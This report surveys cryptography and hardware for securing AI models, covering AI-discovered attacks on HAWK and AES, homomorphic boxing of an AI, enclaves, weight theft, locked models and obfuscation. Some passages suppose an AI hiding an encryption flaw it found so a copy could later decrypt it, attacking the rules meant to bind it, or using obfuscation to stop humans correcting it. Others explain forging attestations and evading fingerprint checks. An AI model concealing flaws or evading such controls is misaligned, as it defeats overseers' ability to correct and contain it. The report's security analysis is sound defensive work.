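HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers published as a target. Straznickas and Weis recovered keys for it on a single 96-core server, but they didn't attempt HAWK-512. If breaking HAWK-512 took 2^108 operations, a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten million years. If the heuristic estimate is right, the same machine would need less than a month. Neither figure includes the time spent accessing memory.

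Anthropic ran several Mythos agents together, with mathematical software and access to published research. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the project. One agent dismissed the central idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

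The attack is still exponential, so doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security. In the table, attacking HAWK-1024 may still take up to 2^182 operations, and even the heuristic estimate is close to the 2^150 that the designers had claimed for HAWK-512. But larger keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and that they withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the attack was published. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal.

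### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result concerns AES, which a developer might well use to protect weights stored on a disk. AES-128 encrypts each block of data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos improved the best known attack on the seven-round version.

The 2013 attack required guessing nine bytes of key material. Mythos found a calculation whose result doesn't depend on one of these bytes, so the attacker doesn't have to try its 256 possible values, but each remaining step takes more work. Anthropic puts the net improvement at 200 to 800 times.

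The attacker would still have to get 2^105 messages of his choice encrypted under the same key. At a billion billion messages a second, this would take more than a million years. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) also describes a variant that balances data against running time, but it lowers the overall complexity only from 2^99 to 2^96.3. Neither attack extends to the full ten rounds, where the best known attack is only about four times faster than trying every key.

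Nobody can run the seven-round attack to see whether it works. Mythos developed it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because researchers could test whether the key it produces signs messages.

### How much human review is worth

Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, thought the HAWK result was very meaningful and the AES result was a small increment. The HAWK attack concerned him because it contained no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which he considers the kind of work AI is good at.

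HAWK's designers and earlier attackers also stress how close people had come to finding the attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Daan van Gent says his earlier work with Pulles was missing one modest step. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a person reached similar results later the same week. He thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step.

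So we can learn little from the attack about whether an AI can come up with a deep new idea, but it shows how incomplete the human search had been. The ideas behind it were already published, and NIST had asked for more research on this particular part of HAWK's security. Still, the scheme passed two rounds of expert review without anyone reporting the weakness. Cryptographers normally treat passing such a review as evidence that a scheme is safe, and that evidence now looks weaker.

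According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, Hengyi Luo reported on NIST's forum that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced a separate attack on HAWK with little human guidance. This attack is weaker because it needs searches in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512 instead of 257. HAWK's designers were still checking it in late July, and the claim that GPT-5.6 produced it rests on Luo's post.

A broader test is CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks described in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026). Five AI models each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which the benchmark listed no practical attack. The models also found an error in the published security proof of the KINDI scheme. Such errors are a separate danger for an encrypted AI, because a scheme may be insecure even if its hardness assumption is true, when the proof that its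 security depends only on that assumption is wrong.

AI can also help refute false attacks. In June 2026, Cong Ling and three colleagues conjectured that an attacker could break HAWK in polynomial time, a weakness that larger keys would not have fixed. Saarinen spent two days implementing their attack with the help of two AI models. When he doubled the dimension from 8 to 16, a quantity that affects the number of attempts needed rose from 242 to 87,330. Ling and his colleagues had claimed that the work grew roughly with the cube of the dimension, which would have meant an eightfold increase.

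Ling later wrote that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis, and that in the worst case it might break every cryptosystem humans have designed. Two weakened or broken candidates fall far short of that, and AES is barely weaker than before. But Green also thinks public-key cryptography is at much greater risk than AES. Designers can make a cipher like AES as messy as they want, while public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure with a shortcut for the key holder. He thinks too few people have studied these structures for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain, and he includes lattices among the less explored ones.

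### The problem beneath homomorphic encryption

The security of CKKS and most other current homomorphic schemes depends on a lattice problem called learning with errors, in which the attacker has to find secret numbers from equations that are all slightly wrong.

Suppose the secret numbers are 4 and 7. The exact equations 3s + 5t = 47 and 2s + 9t = 71 are easy to solve. If the published totals are 48 and 70 instead, solving the equations gives s as about 4.8 and t as about 6.7, which round to 5 and 7, so s is wrong. A real scheme has hundreds or thousands of unknowns and uses arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Combining the equations then makes the errors grow until they hide the answer.

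The attack on HAWK doesn't break homomorphic encryption. HAWK rests on a different problem, recognising a lattice in disguise, and Straznickas and Weis place it outside the learning-with-errors family. CKKS also uses polynomials in which x can be replaced with −x, but besides this symmetry the attack needs the particular form of HAWK's public key, which lists the lengths and dot products of the secret arrows, and a numerical property of the secret key. The attack doesn't even work on Falcon, another lattice-based signature scheme.

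Researchers have attacked learning with errors directly, including with machine learning. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) reports that some attacks recovered secrets at standard settings for homomorphic encryption, with 1,024 unknowns. These secrets contained only 1, 0 and −1, and were mostly 0. Designers sometimes choose such secrets to make encrypted computation faster. The attacks are a good reason to avoid very sparse secrets, but they don't break learning with errors in general.

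SALSA, one of the four attacks in that comparison, trains a neural network on samples of the equations. Mythos instead read papers and reasoned about the design. So the fact that a network learns little from encrypted samples doesn't show that the encryption is safe from an AI that does mathematics.

In August 2026, Daniel Simon caused more serious alarm by publishing what he said was an efficient quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices. If the algorithm had worked, it could have threatened learning with errors as well. Saarinen reported that at least two steps in the proof looked wrong, and three other cryptographers then proved that the algorithm doesn't solve the problem.

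Researchers have studied learning with errors for about twenty years, since Oded Regev introduced it in 2005, but HAWK for less than four, so learning with errors is a considerably safer assumption. It will look safer still if today's AI systems search hard for an attack and fail. But Christiano's box is meant to contain a superintelligence, and the failure of weaker systems is limited evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

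### An AI that never sees its own ciphertext

Mythos had HAWK's full specification and public keys to practise on. An AI running under homomorphic encryption is in a much worse position to attack its own encryption, because its program calculates with the hidden values as if they were unencrypted and never sees the ciphertexts that represent the AI.

The AI might still find a flaw in the scheme, particularly if its operator had included cryptography papers in its data. But it would have no ciphertext to attack, and it couldn't tell anyone about the flaw unless the message passed the release check.

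However, a flaw would undo Christiano's proof, which equates any noticeable effect of running Hal with breaking the encryption. It still seems unlikely that heat from a processor would happen to perform a sophisticated mathematical attack. The practical danger is someone outside the box who has a copy of the ciphertext and knows how to break it.

That someone could be an AI. Developers normally train and test a model unencrypted, and during that time it could study the scheme they plan to use on it. If it found a flaw and didn't report it, another copy still running unencrypted could later use the flaw to decrypt the encrypted copy, provided it could get the file.

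Before encrypting an AI, developers could ask it to look for flaws in the encryption scheme. If it reports a practical attack, they can test the attack, as Anthropic did with HAWK. If it reports nothing, they can't tell whether it failed to find an attack or is hiding one. Even a model with no reason to hide anything can give up too early. Mythos at first told its operator there was nothing easy to find in AES, and found the improved attack only after several prompts to keep looking for something new.

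An AI that has to obey signed rules is better placed to attack than a boxed one. It runs in readable form, and Wang and colleagues assume that it knows every detail of the system's design, which would include the public keys used to check signatures. The attack on HAWK starts from a public key and produces a key that can sign, so it is a counterexample to the claim that the only remaining attack is to search for the key. Wang and colleagues could reply that they would use a better-established scheme, but their guarantee would then depend on that scheme's assumption, however intelligent the AI is.

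### Larger keys and other precautions

Larger keys help against attacks like the one on HAWK, because the attacker's work still grows exponentially with key length. A cautious designer could choose keys that would remain secure even if a new attack halved their strength. Larger keys would do little against a polynomial-time attack. If the attacker's work grew with the cube of the key length, doubling the key length would make the attack only eight times as much work. SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant cryptography, survived until 2022, when researchers broke it in about an hour on a laptop.

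Homomorphic encryption is already very slow, and extra security would make it slower. Doubling the length of the polynomials in CKKS would make each operation take at least twice as long. Each ciphertext would also hold twice as many numbers, which would make up for much of the slowdown if the server could fill all the slots. The server often can't do this when the model is writing one answer at a time.

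The harm from a broken scheme also depends on what the attacker already has. If someone breaks a signature scheme, the operator can switch to a new one and stop accepting the old signatures, but a developer can't replace the encryption on a stolen copy of a model. The thief can keep the file for ten years and decrypt it when somebody publishes an attack. The model may be obsolete by then, but if it was dangerous when he stole it, it will probably still be dangerous.

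Developers can protect stored weights by encrypting them twice, with schemes that rest on different assumptions, so that a thief has to break both. Doing the same for a running model would be far too slow. If each layer of homomorphic encryption slowed the computation by a factor of 10,000, two layers would slow it by a factor of 100 million.

Another option for signatures is to base their security on a messy cipher like AES, as the NIST candidate FAEST does. Homomorphic encryption can't avoid neat mathematical structure this way, because outsiders have to be able to add and multiply the encrypted numbers.

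The remaining option is to avoid hardness assumptions, as Terrisse's three-party design does. But it might be easier for an AI helping a thief to trick two of the parties into handing over their shares than to break learning with errors.

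## Hardware enclaves against theft of model weights

Hardware enclaves avoid most of the slowdown of homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation because they decrypt the weights inside a protected part of the processor and compute on them there. Magri and colleagues note that production systems today mostly use enclaves.

Ordinary encryption protects a weights file on disk or in transit, but a server without an enclave keeps readable weights in memory while it serves customers. The operating system can read them there, and so can the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers. An intruder who takes over either program can copy the weights without breaking any encryption. Enclaves are meant to keep the weights unreadable to both programs.

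### How an enclave gets the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes the usual procedure.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file in the cloud. The key to the weights stays on a key server, a machine that gives out keys only under fixed rules.
2. A cloud server loads a program into an enclave. The chip calculates a hash of this program, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone has changed a single character.
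3. The program creates a new public key and a matching secret key, which never leaves the enclave.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the hash and the new public key. This is the attestation.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
6. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights and starts answering questions. The answers leave the enclave, but the weights don't.

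Suppose an intruder alters the program so that it saves the decrypted weights to a disk. The altered program still starts, but its hash is different, so the key server does not release the key and the program cannot decrypt the weights.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether that program is secure. If the approved version already contains that extra line, because of a mistake or a bribed programmer, the hash still matches and the weights leak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code, which contains no secrets. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program, so that the parties can check that the approved hash belongs to the code they read.

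The key server also relies on the manufacturer's word that the signature comes from a genuine chip.

Language models run mostly on graphics processors, so an enclave in the main processor is not enough to protect the weights. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to support an enclave, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). The enclave covers the whole chip, but the weights pass through the main processor first, so it needs an enclave too. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between graphics processors, which matters for a model too large for one chip.

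### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of the same server with the protection switched on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, seems to have an interest in finding a small slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a similar comparison, run for Mozilla on the older H100 chip.

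| Chip | Task | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | Run a 229-billion-weight model on four chips | about 1.5% |
| B200 | Run the same model on eight chips | about 3% |
| B200 | Run a model on one chip with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| B200 | Train a model on eight chips | 10–13% |
| H100 | Run Mistral-7B | 15% |
| H100 | Run Qwen3-30B | 17.5% |

The Mozilla team reports its results as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the lost speed by the slower speed, whereas the table divides it by the normal speed.

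The delay comes from encrypted traffic. The calculations themselves are no slower, because the data is unencrypted inside the chip. With the protection on, every command that the main processor sends to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the processor sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, and the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the time per step rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. The 35–39% in the table is mostly due to software problems of this kind, which developers can fix.

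On the H100, a complete request took 21 to 27% longer with the enclave. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would therefore take less than 13 seconds, compared with days under homomorphic encryption.

The overhead is less certain for training. An overhead of 13% would add about 12 days to a three-month run, which a developer could probably accept. But Asad and Grunseid measured a single server, and the largest training runs use many servers that constantly exchange data. They expect protection to be harder in that setting and give no overhead figure for it.

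Neither team tested whether the enclave keeps attackers out. The Mozilla team also did not enable Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine starts with.

### Hiding the user's data or the weights

Companies use enclaves to hide users' data or to hide model weights, and a system can do either without the other. To hide a user's data, the user's device checks the enclave's attestation and then encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it, while to hide the weights, the developer's key server checks the attestation.

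Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers AI requests from Apple devices, is designed to protect the user's data. Apple publishes a record of every version of the server software, and a device sends its request only to a server whose attestation matches that record. This is meant to let users confirm that Apple can't read their requests, but it doesn't protect the model weights from Apple or from anyone who breaks into Apple's systems.

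The AI company Cohere offers a product with a similar aim. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, none of the cloud provider, the model supplier or Cohere itself can read a customer's questions and answers. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a service run by Intel checks the attestation, so customers don't have to trust the cloud provider's claims about its own machines.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a system for a developer whose model runs on somebody else's computers. The system is supposed to hide the weights and their keys from anyone with privileged access to those computers, including support staff.

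*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues for using the same enclaves to protect model weights and users' questions, so that a thief would have to break the same protection to get either. This is convenient for a developer, but hiding the questions also prevents its staff from noticing misuse, as homomorphic encryption does. An automatic filter inside the enclave could still screen the questions, and Anthropic has considered requiring a signature from such a filter before the model runs.

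### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
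| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of stored weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | A key management system for all keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Enclaves, "when available" |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

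Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. The experts disagreed about much of SL4 and SL5 but overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were the right next step for protecting weights. RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production in mid-2024. It also concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres.

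According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's conditions for using enclaves, the enclave must resist physical attack, it must create and store the key to the weights itself, and someone must audit and sign its program in advance. The second condition rules out the convenient option of letting a cloud company's key service hold the key.

### Anthropic's design

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) describes Anthropic's own plans. Because not every AI chip fully supports enclaves, Anthropic was working on a small trusted program, the loader, that sits between the chip and the rest of the server. Only the loader handles readable weights. It runs only code that several engineers have reviewed and an internal server has then signed. Engineers can then change the rest of the system freely without putting the weights at risk.

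The loader runs on a virtual machine, which the hypervisor separates from everything else. Anthropic wrote that the features needed to share encrypted memory with an AI chip were not yet well established, and that until they were, it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. Anthropic called the work early and said it was too soon to predict the results.

In this design, attestation limits which programs can receive the key, but part of the memory protection that defines a full enclave is missing. An outside hacker who gets into an ordinary part of the server would still face a real obstacle, but a dishonest employee of the cloud provider who controls the hypervisor would face a much smaller one.

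Anthropic was also considering a limit on how much data can leave a server that holds readable weights. Such a limit would slow theft much more than normal use, because text takes up far less space than weights. At one megabyte a second, a server could send about 250,000 tokens of text every second, but copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. RAND's experts disagreed about limits of this kind. Some thought they were extremely useful, while others thought they would seriously hamper legitimate work without stopping thieves.

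### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The first two work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, by a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, works on DDR5, the current type. The attacker has to open the machine, but the equipment costs less than $1,000 second-hand, and the researchers say a computer hobbyist could carry out the attack.

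The attacks work because these processors encrypt their memory without fresh randomness, so an observer can learn to recognise certain values.

The attack can reveal the key a processor uses to sign attestations. Anyone who has that key can forge a statement that an approved program is running in an enclave when there is no enclave. A key server that accepts the forgery will release the key that decrypts the weights. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies on the enclave in the main processor.

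An attacker could forge an attestation from anywhere by buying a server, extracting its attestation key at leisure, and using it to deceive a developer's key server over the network. The developer can make this harder by releasing keys only to specific machines it knows, instead of to any genuine chip.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no countermeasures, because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors among those affected, and Asad and Grunseid measured such low overhead on a server that uses them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody had found evidence of the attack in real use, and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

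RAND's scheme calls for enclaves at SL4, provided they resist physical attack, but processor makers say their enclaves are not designed to do so. The security of an enclave at that level is therefore limited by the physical security of the building.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. TDXRay, an attack presented in 2026, lets whoever runs the server reconstruct a user's questions word for word from an Intel enclave. It tracks which parts of memory the program uses as it splits the text into tokens. This exposes users' data but not the weights. HyperTheft, an attack from 2024, recovered weights from a protected neural network by observing changes in encrypted memory.

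In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for cheap consumer computers. Such keys are built into the hardware, so Intel can't replace them with a software update. Nobody has shown that the same attack works on a server processor.

### A thief, an insider and a state

Imagine a developer that stores an encrypted model in the cloud and runs it in enclaves.

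If a thief copies the weights file from storage, encryption alone keeps him from using it. On an ordinary server, however, he could still look for the decrypted weights in memory or for the key on an administrator's machine. With an enclave, he can't read the memory, and the key goes only to approved programs.

A thief can still keep the encrypted file and wait. If he also recorded the key server's reply to an enclave, and a quantum computer later breaks the public-key encryption protecting that reply, he will have the key to the weights. He might also find another copy. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. An old, unencrypted backup would let him bypass the enclave.

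An insider already has a valid login, so whether he can steal the weights depends on what that login allows. If he administers the servers, he can restart or delete the program in the enclave but can't read its memory, so he can't take the weights from it. This is the enclave's clearest advantage over ordinary encryption. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a major risk, but disagreed about whether a developer has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. An enclave could let hundreds of engineers run the model without letting anyone copy it.

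The insider has a much better chance of stealing the weights if he administers the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a developer's main administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The intruder finds the encrypted weights, adds himself to the key service's access rules, and decrypts the weights without having to attack the enclave. Nvidia likewise says its system does not protect against a compromised key administrator.

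An insider could also run an old version of the enclave program that has a known flaw. If nobody has removed that version's hash from the approved list, the key server will still give it the key, and the flaw may let the insider take the weights. Developers can log every use of the key, keep the key server disconnected except when a model has to start, and require several people to approve any change to the server's rules.

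The last case is a state's military takeover of the data centre, one of the 38 attack methods that RAND expects developers to consider. If the staff cut the power in time, the soldiers get encrypted disks and memory whose keys are gone. If the machines are still running, the state has the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models, and far more money and patience than a hobbyist. An enclave would slow the state down but can't be relied on to prevent the theft.

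The state may not need to attack the chip if the key server and its staff are in that state's territory, because it can seize the server and give the staff orders. RAND warns that developers find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services carry out such operations at home. A key server abroad would help only if its staff learned of the hardware's seizure before the next request for a key.

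### Copying a model without its weights

Someone who wants the model's abilities can also get them through distillation, by asking it a large number of questions and training a second model to imitate its answers. The second model is usually an imperfect imitation, but they control it and can remove any restrictions it has. RAND lists distillation among its 38 methods, along with extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from the model's responses.

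An enclave does not prevent either, because customers have to be able to read the answers. Generating the answers is also inexpensive. RAND estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million answers of 500 tokens each would cost less than $2,500 to compute. A customer would pay more than that, and training the imitation would cost extra.

Developers can limit how many questions one account may ask, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, and look for suspicious patterns. A careful imitator would spread questions over many accounts, and would also benefit from an enclave that hides users' questions, since the developer could no longer compare them. RAND's experts agreed that they were very unsure how well such attacks and the defences against them work.

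A rival could also train a similar model from scratch if it knew how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this knowledge, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories rather than stored in one file that a developer can lock away. Someone could explain some of it in a brief conversation.

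## Locked models and misuse by outside users

A hospital may want to run an AI model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. The developer may be willing to sell a copy, but not one that a dishonest employee could pass on or retrain to help criminals. Locked models are meant to satisfy both sides by giving the customer the whole model in a form that runs only with the developer's permission and, ideally, can't be changed for harmful ends.

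### Encrypting every weight separately

*Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) proposed an early lock that works on any finished network. The owner picks a master key and uses a key schedule, a procedure for deriving many keys from one, to produce a separate key for each weight. The owner then XORs each weight with its key and replaces the result with its corresponding entry in a fixed table.

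Suppose a weight is 1011 in binary and its key is 0110. XORing the two gives 1101, which the table might replace with 0010. To unlock the weight, the customer's computer uses the table in reverse to turn 0010 back into 1101, then XORs that with the key to recover 1011. With the wrong key, it gets some other number.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay built their lock using the substitution table and key schedule from AES. They tested it on three small networks that sort images into ten classes. The largest had about 1.25 million weights, and Llama 3 8B has more than 6,000 times as many. The networks were as accurate as before with the right key, but did no better than guessing with wrong keys.

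The encryption is much weaker than AES because it scrambles each weight only once. Anyone who knows an original weight can reverse the table lookup and calculate that weight's key. The AES key schedule is also reversible, so knowing a few neighbouring weights could reveal the master key. An attacker may well know some original weights, because developers often adapt a public model and leave parts of it unchanged.

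A stronger cipher would fix this, but it wouldn't stop a paying customer from copying the unlocked model. Deep-Lock decrypts the weights again for every question, so an unlocked copy doesn't stay in memory. But the computer still needs readable weights while it calculates, and whoever controls the computer can save them. Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest storing the master key in a security chip, which protects the key but not the decrypted weights.

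### Removing a lock by retraining

Other locks leave the weights readable, but the network works properly only if the user supplies a key. *SpanKey* (2026) describes a network with an extra answer, "reject", for users without the right key. An attacker who has the weights can remove this answer and briefly retrain the network on a few labelled examples. This requires no knowledge of the key, because the network's ability to recognise images is still in its weights.

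Several groups have measured how well a locked network works after retraining. An unlocked network in the *LymphNode* (2026) tests scored about 95%.

| Lock | Image set | Data for retraining | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN | Fashion-MNIST | 10% of the training data | 82.4% |
| HPNN | CIFAR-10 | 10% of the training data | 78.5% |
| Deep-Lock | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 10% of the training data | No better than guessing |
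| LymphNode | CIFAR-10 | 10% of the training data | 52.5% |
| Passport | CIFAR-10 | 10% of the training data | 54.9% |
| SpanKey | Ten classes | 50 examples | 97.9% |

The LymphNode figure looks encouraging, but the simulated attacker used a standard training method and didn't know how the lock worked. Security tests should normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and researchers publish them.

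The attacker in Alam and Mukhopadhyay's Deep-Lock test had a tenth of the MNIST training set, or 6,000 images, and would probably have done better by discarding the encrypted weights and training a new network. In the SpanKey tests, a new network trained on only 5,000 examples reached 96.9% accuracy. The Deep-Lock test shows that the locked weights are useless as a starting point. This hardly matters for a small image classifier, which is cheap to train, but it would matter a great deal for a language model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

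### A token for every question

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) tries to define what a good lock would have to achieve. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, meaning that customers can run the model on their own machines, the owner can charge for each use, and the model gives useful answers only when the owner's rules allow it.

In this scheme, the customer's computer calculates a fingerprint of the question and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, the owner signs the fingerprint with a secret key and returns the signature as a permission token that works only for that question. The model should answer almost as well as the original with a valid token and much worse without one, and the lock shouldn't slow it down much.

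An attacker who can read every number in the locked file and buy tokens for some questions must still be unable to build a copy that works without tokens or make a valid token for a new question.

If a program simply checks the signature and then runs the model, an attacker can find the check and delete it. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to entangle the check with the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model.

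They also prove that no lock is perfect. An attacker with unlimited time and tokens can collect enough answers to train an equivalent model, which is distillation again. According to another of their theorems, he can do this once he has roughly

N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers. Here ε is the error he will accept, δ is the chance that he fails, d measures how varied the functions are that this kind of model can represent, and C is an unspecified constant. To halve the error, he needs about four times as many answers.

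Cheng and colleagues conclude that owners must limit how many tokens they issue. That is sensible, but the formula gives little help in choosing the limit, because it gives a number of answers that is enough for an attacker without showing that a smaller number is safe. For a model with eight billion weights, d is probably in the billions. If C were 1 and ε were 0.1, the formula would give hundreds of billions of answers. A customer who trained a useful imitation on a million answers would never come near that limit.

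### Detecting unlicensed use afterwards

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, helps a model's owner find out whether a company is selling more access to the model than it reports, but doesn't prevent anyone from running the model.

Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give particular responses to a set of secret questions, called fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, pays a deposit and promises to request permission for every use. Inspectors pose as ordinary customers and ask the secret questions. If the company's service gives the trained response but the owner has no record of a permission request, the company loses its deposit.

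If a company fails to report a fraction α of its traffic, n secret questions will catch it with probability

1 − (1 − α)^n.

If 5% of traffic is unreported, this probability is 99.4% with 100 questions. Companies often retrain a model for their own purposes, which can erase some fingerprints. If half of them disappeared, the probability would fall to 92%. Cheng and colleagues could add about a thousand fingerprints to a model with seven billion weights without noticeably harming its performance, so an owner could add extra fingerprints to allow for such losses.

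The calculation assumes that the company doesn't tamper with the model's responses. Nasery, Contente and colleagues, a group that includes several of the OML researchers, found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) that a dishonest host could evade the checks in ten recent fingerprinting schemes, almost completely in most cases, and still offer a useful service.

Even with perfect fingerprints, the method depends on inspectors being able to question the model. A criminal group that runs its copy privately offers no public service to inspect, and the threat of losing a deposit does little to deter someone who never paid one. OML 1.0 is a way to collect licence fees from companies that have a deposit to lose. It doesn't meet Cheng and colleagues' own definition of loyalty, which requires stopping harmful answers before the model produces them.

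### Hiding the check inside the model

Obfuscation would make a much stronger lock, because attackers who couldn't take the program apart couldn't delete its permission check or find readable weights to retrain.

Cryptographic access control could also restrict what people can ask a model to do. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, gives the example of a developer who wants to release a program that describes pictures but prevent the public from using it to study individuals. The developer trains a second, simpler program to recognise unacceptable pictures, such as those with a person in them, and combines the two so that only accepted pictures are described. He then obfuscates the combined program so that a hacker can't run the describing part alone.

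*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes obfuscating any public AI system that someone could make dangerous to the public by modifying it or scaling it up. It also suggests letting a developer's own engineers experiment with a powerful system without reading all of its code. But it warns that a misaligned AI could use the same methods to stop humans from correcting it. Even if the AI weren't misaligned, developers would have trouble fixing a fault in a copy they had already released.

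Software companies have long used informal obfuscation, such as renaming variables and adding useless instructions, but Cheng and colleagues expect skilled attackers to break it eventually. Cryptographers have a stricter goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated program came from.

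Cheng and colleagues claim that this kind of obfuscation would be enough to build their lock. They argue that an attack that removed the check from one version of the program would also work on another version in which the check can't be separated. But this is a contradiction only if some version already resists the attack, because an attack that works equally well on both versions doesn't help anyone tell them apart. At most, the argument shows that obfuscation protects the check as well as the best possible version of the program would, and nobody has shown that any version of a neural network resists the attack.

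### How far obfuscation is from a neural network

In 2023, *TASRA* judged these methods promising but too inefficient to be practical. There has been progress since, but the June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) still describes indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical.

The method speeds up one expensive step by an estimated factor of at least 2^118, but another bottleneck still makes the method unusable. The faster step now accounts for less than 10^−31% of the estimated time needed to run an obfuscated program. Even if that step took only a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more than 10^24 seconds, over two million times the age of the universe.

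Working code exists only for very small cases. In mid-2025, *MachinaIO* (Sora and Enrico) reported an implementation that could handle only a few bits of input. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, given that summer, Suegami (2025) explained that the code hid a fixed key rather than a whole program, and that its settings might be less secure than assumed. PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap set a target of at least 64 bits for the third quarter of 2026. A token in Llama 3 takes about 17 bits, so 64 bits would hold a prompt of three tokens.

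The security proof also requires some of the program's settings to grow in proportion to 2^L for an input of L bits, which is infeasible for a prompt of ordinary length. The developers plan to ignore this requirement for now. They point out that smaller settings don't automatically make an attack possible, but the proof doesn't cover a program that uses them.

They would run most of the computation under homomorphic encryption instead of obfuscating large programs directly. The computer would also produce a short proof that it had done the computation correctly. A small obfuscated program containing the secret key would check the proof and decrypt the result. This is close to the restricted key that Christiano hoped for in 2010, which could decrypt only legitimate outputs. For a language model, however, producing the proof and running the obfuscated program would add to the delays of homomorphic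 encryption. The proofs are also more than ten kilobytes long, or 80,000 bits, which is far more input than the obfuscated program can handle.

The hardness assumptions behind obfuscation are a further problem. Some constructions use well-established assumptions, but a quantum computer would break them, as *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) notes. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), the lattice-based alternatives all need new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. *TASRA* asked for obfuscation based on safer assumptions, partly so that future AI systems would be less likely to break it, and the attack on HAWK makes that request look more urgent.

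### Keeping the model on a server

The usual alternative is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and sell access to the model's answers. Since about 2022, writers on AI governance have called this structured access. It needs no new cryptography and currently prevents misuse better than any lock. Customers never receive the weights, so they can retrain the model only through services the developer offers. The developer still has to protect the weights on its servers from theft.

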